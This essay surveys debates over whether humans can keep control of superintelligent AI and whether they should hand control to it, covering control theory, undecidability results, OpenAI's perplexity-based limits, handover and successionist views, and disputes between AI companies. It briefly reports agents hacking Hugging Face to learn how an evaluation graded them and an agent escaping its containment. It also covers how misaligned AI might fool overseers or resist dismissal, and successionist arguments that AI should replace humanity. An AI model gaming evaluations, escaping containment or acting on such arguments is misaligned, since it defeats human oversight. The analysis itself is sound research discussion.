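If the benefits system fails after ten years, the city will need people who can decide claims. A trained clerk might decide ten a day, so 10,000 claims a day would take 1,000 clerks. If the city has kept only ten, cancelling the contract would leave 9,900 people a day without a decision, so the councillors would probably keep the system even if they knew it was unfair.

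Researchers found a loss of skill among Polish endoscopists, which suggests how this could begin, though a Norwegian study found no such loss. Organizations can pay to preserve skills. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. That course takes only a few hours, whereas keeping 1,000 clerks in practice would cost nearly as much as employing them to do the work. A council under pressure to save money would be tempted to let them go.

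Practice does not help with work that people could never do. If a superintelligence designed and ran a kind of power station that nobody else understood, there would be no human operators to call back. People could keep the old power stations in working order, but they would have to accept less electricity if they switched the new one off.

Recent experience shows that people can take back power from an AI while little depends on it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked the software company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped the environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says the pause put it at a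 real competitive disadvantage, but no hospital or power grid relied on those models. A company whose AI ran the banks could not stop it so easily. Aguirre expects that the AI systems in charge will eventually be as hard to turn off as oil companies or the internet.

So the argument makes it likely that people will lose the power to revoke some decisions, but it doesn't show that they must lose that power everywhere. Its weakest assumption is that nobody can enforce a common rule. Some critics therefore look for an argument that would hold even if everybody cooperated.

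### Ferns, thermostats and requisite variety

Aguirre compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the two are so different in speed and range of action that "control" would make no sense. He supports this with the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. In Aguirre's rough paraphrase, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom.

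Ashby's law is more exact. Suppose eight different disturbances can hit a system, and its controller has only two possible responses. If the same response to different disturbances always leads to different outcomes, the controller can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 8/2 = 4. In bits, the variety that remains is at least

log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 3 − 1 = 2.

To guarantee a single outcome, the controller would need all eight responses.

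A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees with one switch, although the room contains more than a trillion trillion molecules of air. Most differences in how the molecules move don't affect the temperature, so the thermostat doesn't need a different response to each one, as Ashby's law would otherwise require. People likewise need fewer responses to control an AI if they care only about a few broad outcomes, such as whether anyone is starving, and the AI isn't working against them. If it were, every new plan it devised would be another disturbance to counter, and people would run out of responses. Ashby's law therefore makes it hopeless to steer a superintelligence in detail or to beat a hostile one, but it doesn't rule out broad control over a cooperative one.

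Aguirre also uses the fern to argue against the idea that each generation of AI could help align the next. The fern charms a first grader into looking after it. The first grader writes instructions for a second grader, who writes instructions for a third grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company will do what the fern wants only as far as its managers happen to care about ferns. Developers have an advantage over the first grader, who can't test or replace the second grader, because they can test a new model before they use it. The comparison still holds if those tests become unreliable once the model is much more capable than the people who designed them.

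### Yampolskiy's arguments

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has collected many arguments that nobody can control superintelligence, most fully in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). In an earlier paper he distinguished four kinds of control by imagining what a driverless car might do when its passenger says "Stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
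| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because exercise would do the passenger good |

With each step down the table, the passenger is safer from her own badly worded orders but decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that no kind of control gives people both safety and the final decision. People live with milder versions of this conflict. A taxi passenger usually wants implicit control, and she can still insist on getting out in the rain. The conflict becomes severe only when the machine understands the situation so much better than she does that insisting on her own choice is nearly always a mistake.

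Some of his other arguments rely more on logic. In one, someone gives a perfectly obedient machine the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done as ordered, so no machine can obey every possible order. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out human control, since soldiers can't obey that order either and generals still control armies.

Yampolskiy also argues that nobody can predict everything a superintelligence will do. If a person could always predict its decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, so it would be no more intelligent than she is. But people can predict results without predicting the steps that lead to them. A chess novice can't predict a grandmaster's next move, but she can predict that she will lose. Passengers who can't fly a plane can predict that the pilot will land it in Madrid. People could make similar predictions about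 an AI if they had good reason to trust its goals, and Yampolskiy's argument doesn't rule out their having such a reason.

Yampolskiy adds that nobody has proved that superintelligence can be controlled, and that those who want to build it bear the burden of proof. That is reasonable when the stakes are this high, but the lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that it is impossible. Aguirre, who holds that human control of superintelligence is almost mathematically impossible, concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

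### An undecidability theorem

Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that nobody can write a checker that examines any program, together with its input, and always answers correctly whether running it would harm people.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run for ever. Suppose the harm checker existed. For any program P, one could write a new program that first runs P in a sealed simulation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program reaches its harmful step only if P finishes, so the checker's answer about the new program would also reveal whether P finishes. This would work for every P, which contradicts Turing's theorem, so no such checker exists.

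A superintelligence could presumably run any program, so Alfonseca and his co-authors conclude that this kind of check can't guarantee that whatever it does is safe. They also show that no program can always recognize whether another program is superintelligent.

The proof has little to do with intelligence. One could use the same method to show that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file, yet people still use computers without losing most of their files. The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program, which leaves at least two options open.

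One option is to study a particular program. We can tell that a program that counts to ten and stops will finish, even without a method that works for every program. Engineers can also design a program so that a proof about it is feasible. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Turing's theorem did not prevent this, because they had written the code with the proof in mind.

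The other is to let the checker return "unknown" and to run only the programs it approves. Such a checker can be right every time it approves a program, but it will also reject many harmless ones. It doesn't have to identify which of the rejected programs are harmful, just as airport staff who ban all sealed parcels don't have to find out which ones contain bombs.

So the theorem doesn't settle the case of a system designed to be checkable, and it doesn't show that anyone can design one that is useful enough. The proof about seL4 compares the code with a written specification, and nobody has written an exact specification of "doesn't harm people". Today's leading models also differ from seL4 because developers train them instead of writing them line by line. A lecture from Gresham College (2026) contrasts "tamed" systems, whose answers people can verify against a known truth, with general-purpose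 language models. On this view, people can't control these models because they can't read them, and can only contain them by watching and filtering what they do.

Aguirre's alternative is to build powerful tools that people can still control. Keep The Future Human describes combining AI components with ordinary software so that people can follow how the parts work together. Some parts might be impossible to understand on their own, but none would come close to AGI. Everyone would prefer such tools if they were as capable as systems that nobody can understand, but if they were slower or weaker, developers would again be under pressure to choose systems they can't control.

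### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI's statement of November 2026 proposes keeping the gap between people and machines small enough for people to stay in control. It calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Constantin reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

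Limiting the gap between AI and human abilities addresses the premise that people can't judge what they can't understand, since nobody would build an AI that was too far beyond them. Reece contrasts this limit with Amodei's approach, which is mainly concerned with how fast AI advances. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Waiting gives people more time to act, but it doesn't restrict how large the gap eventually becomes, as a limit would, provided that someone can measure the gap.

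OpenAI proposes to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model processes a passage one token (a piece of text) at a time and assigns a probability p to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p for the tokens that actually come next, and perplexity is e raised to that number. Lower scores are better. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as predicting a coin toss.

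The log-perplexities in this table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns follow from them if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
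| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most methods for building AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, the natural thing to measure would be how well a model predicts, which is what perplexity measures. Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power, which some earlier proposals would have limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator's point that much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently, and a limit on computing power would miss that progress. Mowshowitz welcomes perplexity as one measure among several.

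O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that a model's perplexity score depends on how the model divides text into tokens and on which text it has to predict. Developers could fix much of this by agreeing on a common text and measuring the score per letter. They would have to keep the text secret, because a model that had already seen it would score too well. OpenAI's figures are for its own private code. O'Shei also objects that perplexity can't show what an AI agent will do once it has access to other people's systems, and this problem is harder to fix.

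Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, has similar doubts. He thinks perplexity doesn't correlate well with everything a model can do, and that limiting it could push companies to put more effort into later stages of training, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step doesn't lower its perplexity. Yet such reasoning can make a model far better at mathematics, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do.

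Perplexity also doesn't measure AI "relative to people", as the proposal needs it to, although it can be used to compare one model with another. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. By this measure, AI passed people years ago, when it was still much worse than they were at planning a wedding. Someone would therefore have to decide what score corresponds to being slightly, or dangerously, smarter than people.

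OpenAI has left open where the first limit should be and how to enforce it, and there may be little time to decide. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from 13 OpenAI models that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

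Monitoring, the proposed first test, may already be close to failing. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes Pachocki's admission in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's current models might be near the limit if the company applied its own test strictly, but a looser application could let it keep raising the limit as its models improve. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, commented that OpenAI's principles were a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

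### Building something narrower

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, proposes limiting what AI is for rather than how intelligent it is. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* quotes his aim of "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI built to "work for, in service of, people and humanity". In his own essay, Suleyman describes systems with limited autonomy that work on particular problems, mostly within one domain. A medical system might diagnose rare diseases better than any doctor but be unable to run a company.

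Suleyman would keep people in control largely by not building the kind of AI that threatens their control. A system built only for medical diagnosis would make revocable delegation much easier. Doctors could compare its diagnoses with biopsies, and a hospital that switched it off would lose those diagnoses but could still run its payroll. Strictly speaking, such a system would not be a superintelligence, because it would surpass people in only one domain.

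It may not be possible to keep the domains apart. A system that understood biology well enough to cure most diseases might also understand how to create them, and one that excelled only at persuasion could be dangerous without knowing any biology. Twenty narrow systems working together might amount to one general system. Companies also have a commercial reason to build general systems, since customers would rather pay for one assistant that can do everything. Suleyman's plan can therefore work only if customers choose narrower products or a rule stops competitors from selling broader ones.

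Aguirre wants governments to forbid AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and smarter than people, while allowing tools that lack at least one of these qualities. According to Import AI's (2025) summary, his later paper *Control Inversion* argues that an ordinary tool gives power to whoever uses it, but a sufficiently capable and autonomous AI would absorb power from its users. If so, a country that won the race to superintelligence would gain nothing, because the AI would end up with the power. Governments that accepted this would have a selfish reason to stop racing, much as American and Soviet leaders came to see that nobody could win a nuclear war.

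The comparison also shows what could go wrong. Everyone could see what a nuclear bomb did, and the United States and the Soviet Union still each built tens of thousands. A government might agree that superintelligence would eventually take power for itself, but expect to stop one step earlier than its rivals, with the strongest AI it could still control.

### Barak's case that people can keep control

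Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues that people don't have to cede control to AI. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he agrees that AI will become far more intelligent than people, and that power could by default become concentrated in a few companies or in AI itself. But he thinks the laws governing how AI improves with more computing power don't determine how people organize society, and that legislators and institutions can decide how much efficiency to give up for autonomy.

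Barak disputes the claim that markets will force people to hand over control, arguing that an economy is ultimately about what humans value. People prize gold mainly because other people do, and they might likewise pay more for decisions made by humans. He also disputes the claim that safety requires putting a government, a careful company or a well-aligned AI in charge, arguing that no one should have a monopoly on intelligence. He attributes the survival of the United States to its checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents.

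Barak shows that no law of nature requires people to lose control. But people might be able to keep control only by acting together, like the fish farmers who each switch off their filter when acting separately. Spreading AI widely, as he prefers, makes this harder because more competitors would own powerful AI and could gain by delegating to it faster. The checks and balances he admires also work partly because presidents, judges and legislators are about equally clever.

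Mowshowitz describes a more technical proposal that Barak published later in 2026. People would use AI to help monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak believes this will fail on the current path and people will quickly lose control. For it to work, somebody would have to cap the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce such a cap. Mowshowitz calls the post excellent of its kind and takes it as evidence for his own view, which he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan".

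### The charge that nobody has a plan

Mowshowitz accepts that AI will make some decisions, since he lets it write code for him. But he thinks every proposed alternative to letting AI take charge either is worse or would soon fail. He quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who thinks organizations end up devoting more and more of themselves to creating advanced AI, whatever their original goals.

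A company with several partial plans may still need a finished one, because the partial plans could all fail for the same reason. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If four approaches each had a 40 percent chance of working, and their successes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 87 percent. But their successes probably aren't independent, because an AI too capable for people to judge its work could defeat all four. Christiano hopes AI systems will find a solution themselves while they are rapidly improving, but people would then have to judge whether it was sound.

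Christiano also estimates that, unless developers slow down, there is a one-in-three chance that within a year an AI will be able to overthrow the government. If he is right, a plan that takes a decade to work out would be of little use.

Mowshowitz is harsh on OpenAI, which has at least named a kind of limit and a way to measure progress. But both depend on the parts that are missing. He would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. That rule is easier to specify than a moving limit, because nobody has to work out how much smarter than people an AI can safely be, but developers would have to give up more to follow it. Like Barak's cap and Aguirre's ban, it would work only if someone could detect a company or government breaking the rule and stop the violator in time.

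## Whether humanity should hand control to AI

Even if people had a reliable way to stay in charge of a superintelligence, they would still have to decide whether to use it. Handover means deliberately giving AI lasting authority over the direction of society. Some people in the AI industry would welcome it, and others merely expect it. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this expectation the industry's "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience at Harvard that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

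Ball also rejects the claim that handover is inevitable. He argued that if people who believe this had known five or ten years ago what today's AI could do, they would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. But he conceded that he could be wrong, and that if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". Someone could think handover is avoidable and still choose it, so whether people should want to avoid it is a separate question.

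People who favor handing control to AI disagree about whose interests count. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes successionists from handoverists. Successionists think AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even if human interests suffer badly. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that having aligned AI in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

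### Government as a service

Alexander defended handover in *Against Against Handover*, an essay of October 2026. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Government is a service that people need, like clean water or medical care.
2. People may automate a service when a machine can provide it better.
3. A fully aligned superintelligence would govern better than people can.
4. So people may let it govern, and would be better off if they did.

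Human governments have failed badly enough to make handing control to AI attractive. Between 1959 and 1961, Chinese officials went on taking grain from villages that had none to spare, and tens of millions of people starved. An AI that cared about the villagers and could count the grain would have stopped taking it. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, describes a similar argument based on self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people have good reason to drive much less. Supporters of the argument think that if AI could prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it would be irrational or even unethical.

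The famine also suggests an objection, which is that rulers govern better when people can remove them. Sen observed that no major famine has happened in a functioning democracy with a free press, because journalists report hunger and voters punish governments that ignore it. But a fully aligned AI would try to feed everyone without that pressure. The third premise is true almost by definition, since an AI that governed worse than people, by people's own standards, would not be fully aligned. This also means that the argument does not apply to any AI whose alignment is in doubt.

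The first premise is easier to dispute. A water company supplies something its customers already want, whereas a government also has to decide what to aim for, such as whether to fund hospitals or warships and who counts as a citizen. People can delegate the work of reaching a goal without delegating the choice of goal, but Alexander would let the AI choose the goals too. In a passage that Teslo quotes, he writes that if people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, they might as well prompt it with "please arrange the world as you see fit".

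### From a guardian to a god

Handing control to AI is the last and most extreme of five arrangements in Alexander's essay, and Teslo thinks Alexander favours it. Parekh lists all five in order, starting with the one closest to human rule.

| Arrangement | What the name suggests | Whether people could take the power back |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | People govern, and an AI steps in if they betray certain founding principles | Only if the AI would accept its own removal |
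| President Claude | An AI heads the government | Yes, if it has to face elections and can lose them |
| Parliament of Angels | Many AIs debate and make the laws | Yes, if people choose the AIs and can replace them |
| Night Watchman | An AI prevents violence and leaves everything else to people | Only if the AI would accept its own removal |
| God | An AI arranges the world as it thinks best | No, unless the AI decides to give it back |

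The Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of Kemalism, the secular creed of modern Turkey's founder, Kemal Atatürk. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Both times it returned power to civilians within about three years, but it hanged the prime minister after the first coup. Elected politicians eventually reduced the army's power, and when some officers attempted another coup in 2016, crowds and units loyal to the government stopped them. A superintelligent AI guardian would have no units that could side with the public against it, so people could curb it only if it let them.

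The night watchman closely resembles the overseer. It would do much less than a president, but it could be much harder to remove. If nobody could ever remove it, it would have more lasting authority than a president who runs everything for four years and then loses an election.

Only the president and the parliament look like revocable delegation, and the right to vote them out would not be enough to keep it revocable. After forty years of President Claude, a country might have nobody left who had run a ministry. Voters would also have to judge the president's record, perhaps using news written by other copies of Claude. A parliament of many AIs would be safer in this respect if different groups of people chose the AIs and the AIs exposed one another's mistakes, but not if they were all copies of one model.

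Teslo complains that supporters of handing control to AI rarely say what it would look like in practice. She thinks the most concrete account so far is *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community.

### Good government and self-government

In 1905 Henry Campbell-Bannerman, soon to be Britain's prime minister, said that good government could never be a substitute for government by the people themselves. People who had lived under foreign rule often felt the same, and few Indians would have given up independence in 1947 in exchange for better British administrators. The philosopher David Estlund argues that an expert may know better than you what you should do without having any authority over you.

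On this view, the argument for handover goes wrong when it judges government only by what it delivers. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, mentions a friend who asked Claude to improve a record for finishing the video game *Pokémon Blue*. The friend had never raced through the game himself, but after a couple of days of prompting he held the world record. He had succeeded completely if the point was to have the fastest run, but had hardly started if it was to become good at racing through the game. Zhou felt the same way about this as about Alexander's proposed prompt.

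OpenAI's *introducing ai futures* lists principles for its work, including that people should keep individual autonomy even if this sometimes means less security or economic growth, and that human institutions should retain "primacy in the direction of world affairs". Ball likewise rejects the "forfeiture of human primacy", though he notes in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), the published version of his lecture, that he speaks for himself and not for OpenAI.

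Supporters of handover can answer that most people already govern very little. Statisticians estimated that an American voter in 2008 had, on average, about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidential election. Someone who traded that chance for a cure for her daughter's leukaemia would hardly be foolish. But 130 million voters together chose the president, and each had one vote, billionaires included. Handing control to AI would end this joint power, and a person can't assess its worth by looking only at her own share.

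Supporters of handing control to AI have a better answer, which relies on the assumption that the AI is fully aligned. If people value governing themselves, a fully aligned AI will leave them plenty of governing to do. It might run the power stations and prevent wars while people still argue over local schools, parks and taxes. Whatever a critic says is missing from life under the AI, Alexander can reply that an AI that cared about people would have included it.

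However, some goods change when someone else provides them. A father who secretly arranges for his son to win every chess game can't give him the experience of being good at chess. Similarly, if towns govern themselves because an AI judges that it is good for them, they do so with its permission. On Pettit's account, this is still domination, even if the master is kind. The AI could remove this objection only by granting self-government irrevocably, so that people could overrule it even when it was right, but this would return the authority that the handover was supposed to transfer.

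The two sides disagree partly about whether having the final say matters in itself or only because it usually leads to better lives. Someone who values it only for its results has no reason to refuse a ruler who is certain to rule better, and even someone who values it in itself may accept that ruler if the alternative is terrible. The AI developer whom Teslo quotes thought permanent disempowerment would be much better than everyone dying, which was the outcome he feared most.

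### Whether anyone has agreed

Teslo doesn't see how most of humanity would consent to handing control to AI. An engineer in San Francisco who switches on an AI to rule the world would also impose it on a fisherman in Senegal who has never heard of the proposal. She told The New York Times that the technology industry used to promise to increase people's agency, but now for the first time had a stated goal of reducing it. She added that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

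A defender of handover could reply that hardly anyone has consented to the government they live under. David Hume argued in 1748 that a poor man does not consent to his ruler by staying in his country, just as a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard when he can leave only by jumping into the sea. A fisherman in Senegal had no say in who would hold nuclear weapons either. If existing governments can be legitimate without everyone's agreement, perhaps an AI government could be too.

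The reply works better for some arrangements than for others. Most people accept governments they never chose partly because they can help to change them. They could help to change an elected AI president, but not an AI god. A handover would be more legitimate if a worldwide referendum approved it than if a company decided alone, but it would still bind those who voted no, and everyone born afterwards, for ever. John Stuart Mill thought that a person's freedom did not include a right to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up all his later freedom. A generation that chose a permanent ruler would be giving up other people's freedom as well as its own.

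### Being sure enough

Alexander would require people to determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned before handing over control. Teslo asks how anyone could determine this. An AI that could predict what would satisfy people could easily satisfy them, and a misaligned AI would have a strong reason to try.

Suppose good human government is worth 60 points, government by an aligned AI is worth 100, and permanent government by a misaligned one is worth nothing. If people are 80 percent sure that their AI is aligned, permanent handover is worth 80 points on average, which beats keeping human government. But suppose they could instead appoint the AI on condition that they can dismiss it. Supervising it costs 2 points, and if it turns out to be misaligned, they remove it and end up with 55. On average this is worth

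0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 55 = 89.4 points.

With these numbers, permanent handover is the best choice only if people are more than about 96 percent sure. So someone who cares only about good results still has a reason to keep the power to dismiss the AI, even if keeping it has some disadvantages.

This reasoning fails if a misaligned AI could stop people from dismissing it. The condition would then work only on aligned AIs, and the value of a handover with this condition would fall to 78.4 points, slightly less than that of a permanent handover. Alexander might say that by the time people give a superintelligence any real authority, they have already bet everything on its alignment. If he is right, it might be sensible to withhold that authority until people are far more than 80 percent sure that the AI is aligned.

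### The dispute between the companies

The argument became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading. Mills reported, citing unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, that some employees had come to agree that a safe transfer of power to superintelligent AI is coming and would often be the right choice. Executives at other companies were objecting to this view, mostly without naming Anthropic. The headline was about surrendering "free will", which describes the issue poorly because people who lose political power can still have free will.

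The article also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 he told The New York Times that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead and give orders to humans, but he was talking about research laboratories, where an AI might take the place of a professor who supervises graduate students. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) repeats the prediction without that context, which makes it sound like a forecast about governments.

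An Anthropic slide made public in a court case described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces it to a 2023 presentation and doubts that the company ever fully approved it.

Amodei responded the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He separated this question from whether AI should do particular tasks on its own. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that in many such cases automation is "clearly desirable" and will save many lives, though he might slow it down to protect jobs. Axios stood by its report.

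Amodei's denial and the report can both be true, because he was speaking about his own opinion and the report's most striking claim was about his employees. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has also disavowed Ball's silent consensus, according to Mowshowitz.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He adds that the view is mainstream among effective altruists, whose movement aims to do the most good and has a lot of influence at Anthropic. Parekh reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said in 2025 that he expected a "handoff". That is some evidence for Williams's argument,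 but people can expect a handoff without wanting one, as Ball pointed out about the whole industry.

The passage by Amodei that is hardest to reconcile with his denial is in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an economy in which AI systems give people resources according to what the systems think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps by a standard derived from human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei offered this as one possibility among several, which is not the same as recommending it. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's plans, checked the denial against Amodei's other public statements and found them consistent. The public record therefore supports Amodei's account of what he wants, but it doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic succeeded.

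Amodei's rivals state their opposition more simply. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Both companies still sell systems that do more and more work without people, which is why Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans. OpenAI can point to its proposed limits on superintelligence as a difference, though it had not published them when Amodei wrote.

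Everyone in this dispute had commercial interests. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately annoyed by talk of handing decisions to AI because they fear it will increase public anger at the industry. Mowshowitz thinks the "top AI executives" in Mills's article are mostly at OpenAI. These motives are a reason to pay more attention to what the companies build than to their public condemnations.

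### Setting interest rates and allocating livers

Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is easy to apply to a driverless taxi. It is harder to apply to a central bank. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for interest rates that roughly matched what the Federal Reserve had been doing:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + w × (output gap).

The output gap is how far the economy is above or below what it can sustainably produce, in percent. The weight w is how much importance the bank gives to that gap, and Taylor set it at ½. If inflation is 4 percent and output is 2 percent too low, the formula gives an interest rate of 6 percent. With a weight of 1, it gives 5 percent. Someone with a £200,000 mortgage would pay £2,000 a year less at 5 percent than at 6, and people living on their savings would earn less.

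A pocket calculator can work out the interest rate from the formula. Choosing how much weight to give unemployment relative to inflation is a small political decision, because it means deciding whose losses matter more. An AI told to keep prices stable "without needless unemployment" would have to choose that weight itself, since the instruction leaves open how much unemployment is needless.

Elected politicians already delegate some decisions. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. In an emergency, the Treasury can overrule the committee for a limited time, with Parliament's approval. An AI could replace the committee without governing Britain, as long as ministers kept these powers and could tell when to use them. When the committee's members disagree, they publish their votes and reasons, and any economist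 can join the argument. But if only another AI could follow the AI's reasoning, ministers would have little to go on except its record, and they might not be able to tell when to use their powers.

Since 2002, the United States has ranked adults waiting for a liver transplant mainly by a score that estimates how likely they are to die soon without one. The score saves lives, and an AI could probably make better estimates. But treating the sickest first is a moral choice. Suppose one patient is 62, will die within weeks without a transplant and would gain six years from one, while another is 30, can probably wait a few months and would gain thirty years. Even perfectly accurate survival estimates would not settle which of them should get the liver.

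The score also underestimated how ill many women were, because it relied on a blood test that tends to give lower readings in women than in men with the same degree of kidney damage. Researchers could find this fault because the formula was public and short, and in 2023 the transplant system changed it. If an AI weighed ten thousand facts about each patient, years might pass before anyone could show why women were waiting too long for livers.

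Amodei's February remark about life-critical cases suggests that he would turn liver allocation over to AI, while his November post suggests that he wouldn't if allocation counts as governing. He could reconcile the two by saying that people should choose the aim and AI should pursue it. That position is reasonable and close to revocable delegation. But under it, whether a job counts as a task depends on who sets its aims and who can change them, so a list of permitted jobs can't separate tasks from governing.

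One of Amodei's own examples shows this too. He says AI may write software from beginning to end, but the next version of Claude is also software. He said that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its successors, and that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself. The Straits Times notes that he didn't say where the limit should be. It also notes that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wants governments to require reports on how much of this work companies have automated.

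Small delegations can also add up. A country might let one AI system set interest rates, another allocate donor livers, and others draft the budget and decide who gets benefits. A minister might oversee each task. But if the ministers all relied on the same AI adviser to judge whether the systems were working, the country would have handed most of its government to AI without ever voting to do so.

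### AI as humanity's successor

Alexander's case for handover depends on what is good for people, but successionists drop that requirement. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, has argued since at least 2023 that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. In a 2025 interview he gave four reasons to expect succession: no one body speaks for humanity or can enforce a single plan, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at human level, and over time the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

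These are reasons to think that succession will happen, but they don't show that it should. Sutton also suggests that people could regard AI systems as their offspring and take pride in them. Hanson similarly argues that AI would be descended from human culture, and that our biological descendants will also end up with values that would horrify us. He asks, in effect, why we should be entitled to stop our machines from changing if we don't think we are entitled to stop our great-grandchildren.

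Other versions are more enthusiastic. Teslo quotes an essay by Ginevra Davis, *The Silicon Man*, which calls humanity "an intermediary step" and compares it to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then has no further role. Elon Musk has described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for such a "biological bootloader". According to Teslo, Musk first became interested in AI because he wanted to fight this kind of view, which he attributed to Larry Page of Google.

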